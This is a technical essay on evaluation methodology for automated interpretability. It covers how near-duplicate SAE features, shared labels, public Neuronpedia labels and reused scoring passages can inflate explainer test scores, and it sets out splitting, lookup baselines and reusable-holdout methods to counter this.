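A test score can be too high even if the team runs the test only once, because the explainer may have trained on test features or very similar ones. To prevent this, teams usually check that no feature number appears in both the training and test sets, as Meng and colleagues did for each dictionary. But two features with different numbers can respond to the same words, point in almost the same direction and have the same label.

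Near-duplicates of training features do no harm in a random test set if the team trains an explainer on part of a dictionary and will use it to label the rest, because the remaining features have near-duplicates in the training set just as often as the test features do. But the score is misleading if the team presents it as evidence that the explainer can describe directions unlike any it has trained on. If the test labels got into the training data, the score is too high for both purposes.

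### Different numbers, similar features

Researchers usually compare two directions $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always score close to 0.

Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts. A small dictionary might have one feature for rivers, while a larger one has separate features for river names, flooding and riverbanks, whose decoder directions are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites earlier work in which features that behaved alike in dictionaries of different sizes formed clusters with high cosine similarity. It also reports that some features in large dictionaries have no counterpart in smaller ones, so not every extra feature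 comes from splitting.

Neighbouring layers are another source of near-duplicates. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the vector it received, so a direction often means much the same thing one layer later. When Li and colleagues held out 50 of about 131,000 features in each layer, a test feature's counterpart in the next layer had a 99.96% chance of being in the training set.

Features can also share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyzes public, expert-written labels for 722 features of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. (The total is slightly uncertain because the paper's counts for the two models add up to 747, and it mentions only one duplicate.) The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features at 18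 sites in the two models. On average, knowing a feature's label narrows the 722 candidates to about seven.

If a team held out a random tenth of this collection, at least 74% of the test features would have a training feature with exactly the same label. An explainer that ignored the vector and always answered "plural nouns" would match 14% of the labels word for word. Under Meng and colleagues' lenient judging rule, it would probably also get a YES for labels like "plural animate nouns" and "plural subjects", raising its score to about 27%.

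These figures don't apply to a whole dictionary. The 15 most common labels in the collection all concern singular and plural or words like *he* and *she*, so the experts didn't label a random sample of features. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much but hasn't measured this. Some machine labels are very specific, such as "*Gu* followed by letters or syllables", so the overlap could be lower.

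A team can't find every pair of related features by comparing their directions. Meng and colleagues' explainer described one feature as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", although the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.09. It linked two other features, with a similarity of 0.18, to recent events. Meng and colleagues picked these pairs by hand, so we don't know how common such pairs are.

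### How much can an explainer gain by copying?

Li and colleagues' lookup baseline, which copies the label of the most similar training feature, can help detect overlap between the training and test sets. Its score of 58.5 shows that many test features have a training feature with a related label. The judge gives partial credit, so 58.5 is not the percentage of test features with duplicates, and a score near 58 could come entirely from loosely related labels. Some of the score may also come from common labels that suit many features. A second baseline that copied the label of a random training feature would show how much.

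Copying might also score higher than 58.5. The lookup ranks training features by their inner product with the test feature, which favours long vectors unless all have the same length. It also uses only one neighbour, while a trained explainer could combine what it memorized about several.

The lookup score alone can't show whether the explainer memorised labels. One explainer might recall the labels of similar training features and adjust them a little, and another might work out each description from the vector. Both could score 76. The experiments with smaller training sets are more informative:

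| Trained on | Lookup | Llama 3.1 8B explainer | Qwen3-8B explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 features per layer | about 32 | about 54 | about 25 |
| All training features | 58.5 | 76.2 | 70.3 |

The first row is calculated from Li and colleagues' percentages of the final scores, and the 76.2 is for the Llama explainer with all its weights fine-tuned. With only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, most test features no longer have their closest neighbours in the training set, and the lookup does badly. The Llama explainer still scores about 54, so it must be doing much more than copying the nearest label. The other 22 points of the 76.2 could come partly from closer neighbours and partly from more training examples.

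Qwen3-8B, a model from another developer, scored below the lookup with little data but 12 points above it with all the data. On raw activation vectors from ordinary text, however, Qwen's simulation score was only 21.1, compared with 38.9 for the lookup. Qwen may depend on similarity to its training features, but much of the failure may instead come from the extra layer it needed to translate Llama's vectors into its own space, which had learned only from SAE features. When Li and colleagues first trained such a layer on ordinary text for a 70-billion-parameter Llama explainer, the explainer's score on raw vectors rose from 12.6 to 33.8. In either case, Qwen's good score on held-out features did not reveal the problem.

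### Do other layers hold closer matches?

Li and colleagues ran the lookup once over the training features from all layers and once over only those from the test feature's own layer.

| Vectors to explain | Measure | All layers | Same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama SAE features | Judge | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| Llama SAE features | Simulation | 33.7 | 29.4 |
| Raw Llama activations | Simulation | 38.9 | 40.7 |
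| Differences between Llama activations | Simulation | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE features | Judge | 32.4 | 33.1 |

For Llama's SAE features, searching all the layers raises the judge's score by 4.6 points. The standard errors are about one point, so this is unlikely to be chance. Other layers evidently contain training features that are closer to the test feature, in both direction and meaning, than any in its own layer. A team that separates similar features only within each layer would miss them.

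The Gemma replication doesn't show this advantage, since its 0.7-point gap is within the margin of error. Both lookups also scored far lower than on Llama, possibly because Gemma's dictionaries contain fewer near-duplicates or have noisier labels. The explainer built on Gemma itself scored 43.5 and one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, both clearly better than copying.

Same-layer lookup is the stronger baseline for differences between activations. The Llama explainer's best score on these differences was 34.0, which is 15.5 points above all-layer lookup but only 5.4 above same-layer lookup. A team should report both baselines because it can't know in advance which will be harder to beat.

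### Is a second dictionary a fresh test?

Meng and colleagues' explainer scored higher on a smaller dictionary that was new to it (65.9% on Global Gold) than on the one it had trained on (56.1%). They conclude that what it learned is not tied to one dictionary. This is true in one practical sense, because someone with a new dictionary for this layer can use the explainer without collecting more labels.

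But the two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so they may share many directions. A feature for *forever* in the small dictionary could have a near-twin in the large one, and the explainer may have trained on that twin's label. The training set contains only 18% of the large dictionary's features, but the chance that it includes the twin could be much higher. If a small-dictionary feature passes the gold filter, its twin will probably pass the looser training filter because it responds to much the same text. At least 50,200 features of the large dictionary passed the training filter, and the team trained on 48,000 of them. If few others passed, the training set could contain up to 96% of the qualifying twins.

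To use invented figures, suppose 30% of the small dictionary's test features have a twin in the training set, and the explainer gets 90% of those right. They contribute 27 percentage points to its overall score, so to reach 65.9% it needs (65.9 − 27) / 0.7, or 55.6%, on the rest. That is almost exactly its score on the original dictionary, so twins could in principle explain the whole rise.

Agreement also rose on Global Train-Standard, from 52.3% to 64.4%, but fell on Low-Index Gold. If twins were the main cause, agreement would probably have risen on the low-numbered features too. Smaller dictionaries may simply have broader features that are easier to describe, and some other difference between the dictionaries may have affected the low-numbered ones.

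Research on how much dictionaries overlap doesn't settle the matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found features in a larger dictionary that closely resemble several features in a smaller one. *Position* (2025) reports that features' explanations are more similar when separate training runs find the same features more consistently. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) argues that separate runs can produce quite different dictionaries. For a small Pythia model, matched features were less similar on average in larger dictionaries and more similar after longer training. Meng and colleagues' dictionaries are both large, so they may overlap less than smaller ones would.

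The team could check this without any new labels. For each test feature in the small dictionary, it would find the most similar of the 48,000 training directions and copy that feature's label. If this lookup scored close to 65.9%, the transfer result would be weak evidence that the explainer can handle unfamiliar directions. If the lookup scored 25%, the evidence would be strong.

### Can public labels reach the explainer or the judge?

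Neuronpedia's labels are public and available for bulk download, so a language model's pretraining data could include them. This can't have happened with the main explainers here, because researchers can train an SAE only on a model that already exists. Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining data therefore can't have included descriptions of its own SAE features, and the same is true of the Gemma 3 models that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned.

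An explainer could have seen the test labels in training if it is newer than the model it explains, as when Qwen3-8B explains Llama's features. The labels would help very little if the explainer receives a feature's vector without its number. A Neuronpedia page links a description to a feature number, such as 96,078, so the explainer could use it only if it had also learned which vector belongs to that number. It might still pick up the usual style of the labels. A prompted explainer is at greater risk because it reads activating passages, and Neuronpedia displays such passages next to the label. If the explainer remembers the page, it can recall the label instead of working out the pattern.

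The labels may also have been in the pretraining data of a judge such as GPT-4.1-mini, though neither Li and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues document this. It would probably not matter much, since the judge is given the reference label anyway. Meng and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to filter their test labels and later as the judge. Its filtering prompts included them, but prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it retained nothing from the labels when it judged.

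The simulator that Li and colleagues used was trained on Neuronpedia labels. If its training data included the test features, it may have learned to associate their exact labels with how those features behave. That would raise the simulation score of the reference labels more than the score of an explainer that words its labels differently, making the explainer's lead in simulation look smaller than it was.

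Accidental leaks are most likely when a team assembles its own data. Meng and colleagues' test sets for their large explainer are public, and anyone who trains a new explainer on Neuronpedia's bulk export for the same dictionary will include those test features unless they remove them first. Features with more than one label can also leak. If each feature has two labels and a team holds out a random tenth of the label entries, about 90% of the test entries will have the same vector in the training set, paired with the other label. A team can avoid this by splitting the features before attaching any labels.

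### What a leak does to the score

Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the test features leaked into the training data. The explainer gets a share $m$ of those right and a share $p$ of the others. Its test score is

$$S=\lambda m+(1-\lambda)p,$$

so the leak inflates the score by $\lambda(m-p)$. If 10% of the features leaked, and the explainer gets 95% of those right and 50% of the rest, the score is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54.5%. The leak has added 4.5 points.

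| Leaked share | Score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 52.3% | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 54.5% | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 59.0% | 9.0 points |

A bigger test set doesn't reduce the inflation if the same share of it leaked. With 1,000 features, an inflation of 4.5 points is almost three standard errors, so a team could easily mistake it for a real improvement. With 10,000 features, the same inflation would look even more convincing because the standard error would be smaller.

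If two explainers memorised equally well, the leak would raise both scores and usually leave the better one ahead. But larger models, or models with more training passes over the same data, often memorise more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test features leaked to two explainers:

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 100 leaked features | 55 | 95 |
| Correct on the other 900 | 468 (52%) | 450 (50%) |
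| Total score | 52.3% | 54.5% |

Suppose a tenth of the test features leaked into explainer B's training, and B scores 40 points higher than explainer A on those features. If A is two points better on the features that neither has seen, B still wins the test by 2.2 points. A would need a lead of more than about 4.4 points on the unseen features to win.

If a team knows which features leaked, it can score only the rest. If it knows only roughly how many leaked, it can solve the formula for $p$. For example, an observed score of 56.1% with a 10% leak and $m$ at 95% would mean a true score of 51.8%, but this estimate is only as accurate as the guesses for the leak rate and $m$.

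### Keeping similar features on the same side

To test whether an explainer can handle unfamiliar features, a team can group similar features and assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. The team links two features if their cosine similarity is above a chosen threshold or if their labels mean nearly the same thing. All features connected by a chain of links form one group.

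Here is an invented example with seven features:

| Feature | Layer | Label | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | plural nouns | B (similarity 0.92, same label) |
| B | 11 | plural nouns | A, and C (similarity 0.85) |
| C | 11 | groups of animals | B |
| D | 10 | lessons | E (similarity 0.09, related labels) |
| E | 10 | lessons learned | D |
| F | 12 | forever | none |
| G | 12 | rivers | none |

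With a threshold of 0.8, the groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} and {G}. A random split might put B, E and F in the test set. The explainer would then train on A, which has the same label as B and nearly the same direction, and on D, whose label is close to E's. A split by groups could test on D, E and F and train on A, B, C and G, so that no test feature is linked to a training feature. Only the label comparison links D and E, because their directions are almost perpendicular. The search must also cover all layers, or it would miss the link between A and B.

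Chains can make the groups very large. In the collection McCann studied, joining "plural nouns" with four closely related labels would put 193 of the 722 features in one group. If that group goes into the training set, the test set won't contain any of these features. If it goes into the test set, the score will depend heavily on one grammatical concept.

A simpler method is to choose the test features at random first and then delete every training feature that is too similar to one of them. Chains don't matter here because the team removes only direct neighbours. Li and colleagues would lose 31,000 of about four million training features, or less than 1%, if they deleted 20 neighbours for each of their 1,550 test features. Meng and colleagues could lose 11,000 of their 48,000, or 23%, if they deleted just five for each of their 2,200 test features. Part of any drop in the score would then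 come from having less training data. To separate this from the effect of removing similar features, the team could train a second explainer after deleting the same number of random features, and score both on the same test set. This seems feasible, since Meng and colleagues' largest training runs took about two hours on four GPUs.

Deleting neighbours requires a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Reporting scores by similarity to the nearest training feature avoids having to pick one cutoff and needs no retraining. This table uses invented results for 1,000 test features:

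| Similarity to nearest training feature | Test features | Lookup | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 400 | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Below 0.5 | 400 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 44% | 62% | 62% |

The two explainers have the same total, so they are equally good overall for labelling the rest of this dictionary, but A is the better choice for a dictionary with few familiar directions. B's drop from 95% to 30% doesn't prove memorisation, because isolated features may also be rarer or have worse labels. Comparing B with A on the same 400 features gives better evidence, since the difficulty is the same for both.

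Shuffled labels can show how much of a score comes from common labels and a lenient judge. In the easiest version, which needs no training, the team pairs each of the explainer's descriptions with the reference label of a different test feature and has the judge score the new pairs. If the judge marks 8% of these mismatched pairs YES, about 8 points of the real score could come from descriptions that fit many features. In McCann's collection, two features chosen at random have exactly the same label about 3% of the time.

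In a version that takes more compute, the team trains a new explainer on the same vectors after shuffling their labels. This explainer can learn which labels are common and how they are worded, but not which label belongs to which direction, so it should do no better on the test set than guessing from common labels. If it does much better, it must be getting information about the test features from somewhere other than the training labels. A score no better than guessing doesn't rule out leaks, though, because shuffling also scrambles any test labels in the training set.

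McCann proposes a measure that would detect copied labels more directly. For a test feature and a similar one, the evaluator picks two passages, one that activates only the test feature and one that activates only the similar feature. A language model reads the explainer's description and estimates how likely each passage is to activate the feature it describes. The description earns credit if the first passage gets the higher estimate. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, and a label that belongs to the similar feature should score lower. McCann hasn't tried the measure, and with eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, it would cost about 32 times as much as an ordinary detection test. A team could limit it to test features that have a very close neighbour in the training set, where copying is most likely to raise the score.

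## Which text may write an explanation, and which may score it?

A prompted explainer has no training labels to memorise, but its scores will still be too high if evaluators test a description on the passages used to write it. Each feature has its own small data set of passages that activate it and a much larger number that don't. An explainer that has read 20 activating passages could list the active word from each. That list would score almost perfectly on those 20 passages but might fail on the next 20. Evaluators therefore have to split each feature's passages into one set for writing the description and another for scoring it.

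### Top passages and random ones

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 saw a neuron's strongly activating passages as lists of tokens, each with an activation from 0 to 10. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found this format harder for explainers to use than plain text with the active tokens marked. The OpenAI project's simulation score used five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones.

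Choi and colleagues explain that the random passages are included to penalise broad descriptions. If a neuron responds to one particular verb and the description is "verbs", the simulator will predict activity throughout the random passages, where the neuron is silent. Broad descriptions were a known problem from the start, and the credits of OpenAI's paper name the team member who first noticed it.

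But random passages reveal that an explanation is too broad only when it is very broad, as in the example of the years 2000 and 2001. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, gives another example. A feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but the explanation is only "the word *stop*". Nearly every "stop" in the strongest passages follows one of those two words, and a handful of random passages will rarely contain "stop", so neither set is likely to show that the explanation is too broad.

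### Detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI responded by treating an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating text from other text, and by testing it on many more passages. In the 2024 version of this test, called detection, a language model used the explanation to pick out the passages that activated the feature. Each feature had 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. Paulo and colleagues later raised both numbers to 100.

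Fuzzing tests whether the explanation picks out the right words. The evaluator marks some tokens in each activating passage, and the language model decides whether the marks are correct. For the *forever* feature, "Nothing lasts **forever**" is marked correctly and "Nothing **lasts** forever" isn't. EleutherAI used 50 correctly marked passages and 20 with random inactive tokens marked. A scorer that called every passage correct would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage. That scorer's balanced accuracy would be 50%. The choice of measure mattered because the language model did very badly at spotting the wrongly marked passages.

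| Score | Activating text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (OpenAI, 2023) | 5 of the strongest passages | 5 random passages |
| Detection (EleutherAI, 2024) | 50 passages, from all levels of activation | 20 random passages that don't activate the feature |
| Fuzzing (EleutherAI, 2024) | 50 passages from all levels, correctly marked | 20 activating passages with the wrong tokens marked |

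Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation identified the kind of word well enough but was too vague about the contexts in which those words activate the feature. Across 81 explanations, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

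The choice of scoring text also affects which explanations look good. For a feature about buffers, an explainer that read only the strongest passages described things that separate or protect. When it read passages from the whole range of activations, its description also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score was 0.93 instead of 0.74. The difference would not have shown up in a test on the strongest passages alone. A score on a few top passages is therefore a poor guide to how an explanation does on weaker activations, even if the explainer never read the passages used for scoring. Reading the whole range does not always produce the better explanation, however. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation from the strongest passages scored 0.89, and the one from the whole range scored 0.54.

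Separating the text is easy for common features but hard for rare ones. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 activating passages and scored its description on 100 others, so each feature needed 140. A team that also wants 100 passages for choosing among several descriptions needs 240. In one large dictionary for a Gemma 2 model, about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, too few to supply 240 passages. A team can find more by running the model on more text, or on text closer to what the SAE was trained on. Using text closer to the training data reduced the share of these rare features to about 15%.

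### Ten descriptions and three portions of text

Two portions of text are enough if the explainer writes one description per feature. If it writes several and the team keeps the one with the best score, the scoring text becomes validation data, and the team needs a third portion for the final score.

Here is an invented example. An explainer reads 20 passages (portion 1) and writes ten descriptions of a feature. The team runs detection with each description on 40 other passages (portion 2) and keeps the best. Suppose the ten are equally good and would each classify 75% of all passages correctly. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40, including the portion 3 scores that the team would normally not compute for the losers:

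| Description | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portion 2 | 30 | 28 | 31 | **34** | 29 | 32 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Portion 3 | 31 | 30 | 28 | **30** | 33 | 31 | 29 | 27 | 32 | 29 |

Description 4 wins with 34 out of 40, or 85%. On portion 3 it gets 30, or 75%, which is its true level. Portion 1 can't be used for the final score because the explainer wrote all ten descriptions to fit it. Description 5 did better on portion 3, but the team can't switch to it for that reason unless they have a fourth portion to score it on.

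If the errors were independent, the winner's portion 2 score would average about 85%, according to the formula for the best of several candidates. Adding features doesn't help, because the team picks a lucky description for each one, so the average over 1,000 features is still about 85%. Using more text per feature does help. With 200 passages in portion 2, the winners would average about 80%.

### How Transluce picked its descriptions

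Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used this kind of selection to describe all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama 3.1 8B. They divided a large collection of web text and chat logs into equal training, validation and test portions. For each neuron, the explainer read 10 to 20 of the strongest passages in the training portion and wrote 25 descriptions. A simulator scored the descriptions on the 20 strongest validation passages plus five random ones, and the best description went into the database.

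To train the explainer, the team had an ordinary GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, picked the best by the same kind of score, and fine-tuned the model on those. This built some of the benefit of selection into the explainer. Without fine-tuning, the model needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the fine-tuned one achieved with 50.

Most of the scores that Choi and colleagues report come from the same validation passages they used to choose the winners. When they checked 100 neurons, validation and test scores differed by only 0.04 on average, with the test score often slightly lower. This difference is much smaller than in the example above, probably because the descriptions really differed in quality. Five candidates for one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, so luck hardly affected the choice. The winner listed word fragments such as "ab"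 and "stab", while the others described things like technical terms or capital letters.

An error of 0.04 could still distort close comparisons. The team's descriptions averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could see their validation scores, while the explainer had 25 attempts, so using validation scores would probably have inflated the explainer's results more. The team sensibly used the test portion to score the descriptions each side had selected. It also repeated the comparison with a simulator that had not been trained on machine-written descriptions, and the explainer's lead shrank, with averages of 0.38 and 0.34.

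The team estimated that test scores for every neuron would have taken 116 GPU hours, compared with the 2,891 it had already used for simulation. At the same hourly rate, the test scores would have cost only about $200.

The team also plotted the average winning score against the number of descriptions per neuron and found a smooth curve that kept rising up to 50 descriptions. These are validation scores, so some of the rise is luck, which increases with the number of descriptions tried. Scoring the winners on test passages would show how much of the improvement is real.

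### Explainers that test and revise their own descriptions

An explainer can test a description on new text and revise it, instead of choosing among finished descriptions. OpenAI experimented with revision in 2023, and *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025; appeared at a conference in 2026) builds its whole method around it. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, proposes four explanations and writes short sentences to test each one. The model that contains the feature processes the sentences, and GPT-5 uses the measured activations to accept, reject or refine the explanation, or to try another sentence.

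For one feature of a small Qwen model, the existing explanation was "English negative contractions using *n't*". In tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the final explanation named only "can't". An explainer that reads activating passages has trouble discovering this because those passages don't include the near misses.

The sentences that guide the revision come from GPT-5, and Han and colleagues score the result on two other kinds of text. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the final explanation alone. A sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the original ten passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on stored passages with high, medium and low activations, none of which the explainer read. The team tested ten features in each of four layers of three models,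 120 in all. Averaged over the 12 layers, the results were:

| | Neuronpedia's method | SAGE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Both methods used GPT-5, so a stronger explainer doesn't account for the gains. The much larger gain is on the test that most resembles the revision process, in which GPT-5 also wrote sentences and checked how strongly they activated the feature. The test sentences are new, but an explanation that has survived several rounds of revision is bound to be good for writing more sentences that activate the feature. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalize explanations that are too narrow. If a feature responds to "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", sentences written from an explanation that mentions only "don't" will still activate it every time. The gain of 0.07 is better evidence that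 the explanations describe how the features behave in ordinary text.

Near misses can also come from existing text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble activating text but don't activate the feature. Because one feature can respond to several things, they write each explanation in separate components, then refine it step by step in a branching search. They report that both the component format and the search improve explanations, and that scoring on close negatives exposes biases in existing methods.

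A close negative is a far harder test than a random passage, but once it has been used to revise an explanation, it can't fairly test the revision. Suppose "the bus stop" disproves the explanation "the word *stop*", and the explainer changes it to "*stop* as a verb". The new explanation will pass on "the bus stop" because that phrase prompted the change. The evaluator needs another negative, such as "please stop here", to show that the explanation is still too broad. A team that uses close negatives for both revision and scoring should therefore split them into a set for each, as it would any other text.

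SAEExplainer uses activations to train the explainer rather than to revise a single description. He and colleagues reward a candidate description according to how strongly texts written from it activate the feature. They test only on features not seen in training, so the texts written for the test are also new. The explainer's descriptions averaged 48.6% generative accuracy over six layers in three models. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 43.0%, and Neuronpedia's default labels, on which the explainer was first trained, averaged 27.4%.

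This test, too, closely resembles the reward. He et al. also report an output score, which training didn't reward directly. It measures how well a description reflects the feature's effect on what the model writes. The explainer averaged 67.1%, compared with 59.2% for the default labels. The improvement therefore extends beyond the rewarded skill, but the lead is about 8 points instead of 21.

Another weakness of the reward is that it counts only the strongest activation that any of the texts produces, so a description can score higher by listing many possible triggers, even if only one is right. For a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web programming, the explainer's description named the Dart programming language, two of its libraries, the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". A text that combined most of these reached an activation of 135.5, while the highest value Neuronpedia had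 stored for the feature was 80.6. He et al. take this as confirmation that the method goes beyond its source labels. The new description is clearly better than the old one, which produced no activation, but the text doesn't show which of the listed items the feature responds to. Detection on ordinary passages, including some about Dart that don't activate the feature, would test this better.

### Splitting features and text together

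A team that trains an explainer and also uses text to choose or revise its descriptions has to make both splits. This gives four kinds of score, each of which supports a different claim:

| | Text used to write, choose or revise the descriptions | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| **Features used in development** | The descriptions fit the passages behind them | These particular descriptions are true of their features |
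| **Held-out features** | The method can fit descriptions to passages from new features | The explainer can describe new features from the same dictionary |

Suppose an explainer scores 90% in the top left cell, 80% in the top right, 82% in the bottom left and 70% in the bottom right. Someone who wants to label the rest of the dictionary should expect about 70%. But 80% is the right figure for someone who will only look up the published descriptions of the development features, because they don't need the explainer to describe any others. The scores in the left column are too high for either purpose.

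Choi and colleagues compared their fine-tuned explainers on neurons held out from fine-tuning, but they scored the winning descriptions on the same validation passages they had used to select them. Those results belong in the bottom left cell. Scoring the same descriptions on test passages would move the results to the bottom right.

Prompted explainers have development features too. Paulo and colleagues compared design choices, such as how to pick the excerpts, on just over 500 features. Those features served as a validation set, so the final score should come from different features.

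An explainer that works from decoder directions, like the one Meng and colleagues trained, uses no passages to describe a held-out feature. All of that feature's text is therefore available for scoring, which is an advantage for rare features. The advantage disappears if the team generates ten descriptions and uses a simulator to choose one, because the passages used for that choice can't also provide the final score.

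## How can work on an explainer go on without using up the test set?

A team can keep improving an explainer for as long as it likes if it makes its everyday decisions on validation features and leaves the test labels with someone else until the explainer is finished.

### The order of work

1. Split the features into training, validation and test sets, keeping similar features together if the claim will be about unfamiliar ones.
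2. Give the test labels to a person who doesn't work on the explainer, or to a server that returns only scores.
3. Make every choice on the validation set, including the wording of the judge's instructions.
4. Freeze the explainer's weights, the prompts, the decoding rule, the scoring code and the exact version of the judge.
5. Write down which systems the test will compare, which comparison supports the main claim and how large a difference would count as success.
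6. Score all the systems in one round.

The validation features should come from the same population as the test features. When Meng and colleagues increased the training data of their best explainer from 12,000 labels to 48,000, agreement rose from 49.2% to 56.1% on Global Gold but stayed at 80.5% on Low-Index Gold. A team that validated only on low-numbered features would have seen no benefit from the extra labels.

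Hubis and colleagues built the second step into software. Their system encrypts the test set so that only the people who label it can read it, while developers have full access to the validation set. It also counts submissions and, after an agreed number, prompts the labellers for a new test set and releases the old one to the developers.

Encryption doesn't help much if the labels come from Neuronpedia, where anyone can look them up, but the team can still hide which features the test will use. For example, the person in charge of the test reserves 10,000 features, and the developers remove all of them from the training and validation data. The person in charge then secretly picks 1,000 of them for the test. Once the explainer is frozen, it describes all 10,000, and the judge scores only its descriptions of the 1,000 test features. This prevents accidental contamination, but a developer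 could still cheat by reading all 10,000 labels.

### When the validation set wears out

Validation scores become inflated as test scores do, but sooner, because the team looks at them every day. A team with 3,000 validation features can split them randomly into three portions and use one at a time. When it switches to a new portion, it scores the current explainer on both the old portion and the new one. If the explainer scores 58% on the old portion and 52% on the new one, much of the recent progress was probably luck. A gap of 2 points would mean little, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points.

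Cross-validation lets the team use every training feature for testing too. The team divides the features into five parts, keeping groups of similar features together, and trains five explainers, each on four of the parts. Each explainer describes the features in the part it didn't train on. With 48,000 features, this gives one verdict per feature and a standard error of about 0.2 points, ignoring differences between training runs. For an explainer like Meng and colleagues' largest, the five runs would take about eight hours on four GPUs. Comparing 20 settings would take 160 hours, so cross-validation makes sense only for a few important choices. The team still needs to test the setting it chooses on separate features.

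The team can also draw new validation features and move the old ones into the training set. This takes much less work than replacing a test set because labels made to the looser training standard are good enough for most choices.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets a team consult a sealed holdout set many times. It compares two estimates of the same score and reveals the holdout estimate only if they disagree. In the original version, the other estimate comes from the training set. That would work badly for an explainer that has memorised its training labels, because the two would disagree every time. But the guarantee holds for any other source of estimates, so a team can use the validation score instead. For each explainer, the algorithm works as follows:

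1. Compute the explainer's score on the validation set and on the holdout set.
2. Add random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 4 points.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the validation score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 features in each set and a budget of three:

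| Explainer | Validation | Holdout | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.0% | 52.5% | 1.5 | 4.6 | 54.0% | 3 |
| B | 56.2% | 53.9% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 56.2% | 3 |
| C | 61.0% | 54.8% | 6.2 | 5.0 | 54.1% | 2 |

For A and B, the team learns only that the two scores roughly agree. For C, it learns that most of the apparent improvement was specific to the validation features. The 54.1% is the holdout score of 54.8% with −0.7 points of noise added. The noise keeps any single feature's verdict from noticeably changing the probability of any answer, so the team can't tune its explainer to individual holdout features.

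Dwork and colleagues used Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 percentage points and noise of 1 point, to prevent overfitting in an experiment where an ordinary holdout set had reported 63% accuracy for a classifier that was no better than chance. The analyst could still find real patterns with Thresholdout, and found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label.

But that holdout set had 10,000 items. Sampling error is about 3.2 times as large on 1,000 features, so the equivalent settings would be a threshold of 12.6 points and noise of 3.2 points. With those settings, the team would usually miss a validation score inflated by 10 points. If the team keeps the threshold at 4 points, an explainer that hasn't overfitted will exceed it about 7% of the time by chance, even before noise is added.

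The noise makes this worse. The published algorithm adds more noise to the threshold than to the answers. At a noise rate of 1 point, a 4-point threshold would start out below zero about 22% of the time, and the algorithm would then charge the budget even if the two scores were identical. (The experiment used a different kind of noise, with fewer extreme values.)

The formal guarantee can't be achieved at this size. Suppose a team wants to test 20 explainers with a budget of one and have every answer within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires a holdout set of about 4.5 million features, more than all of Li and colleagues' dictionaries contain. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

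Thresholdout does much better in practice than its guarantee. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) tested it with up to 40,000 questions, some of which exploited earlier answers. With more than 5,000 data points, its errors on all of them were below 10 points. The best proven limits for Thresholdout alone were still too weak to be useful there.

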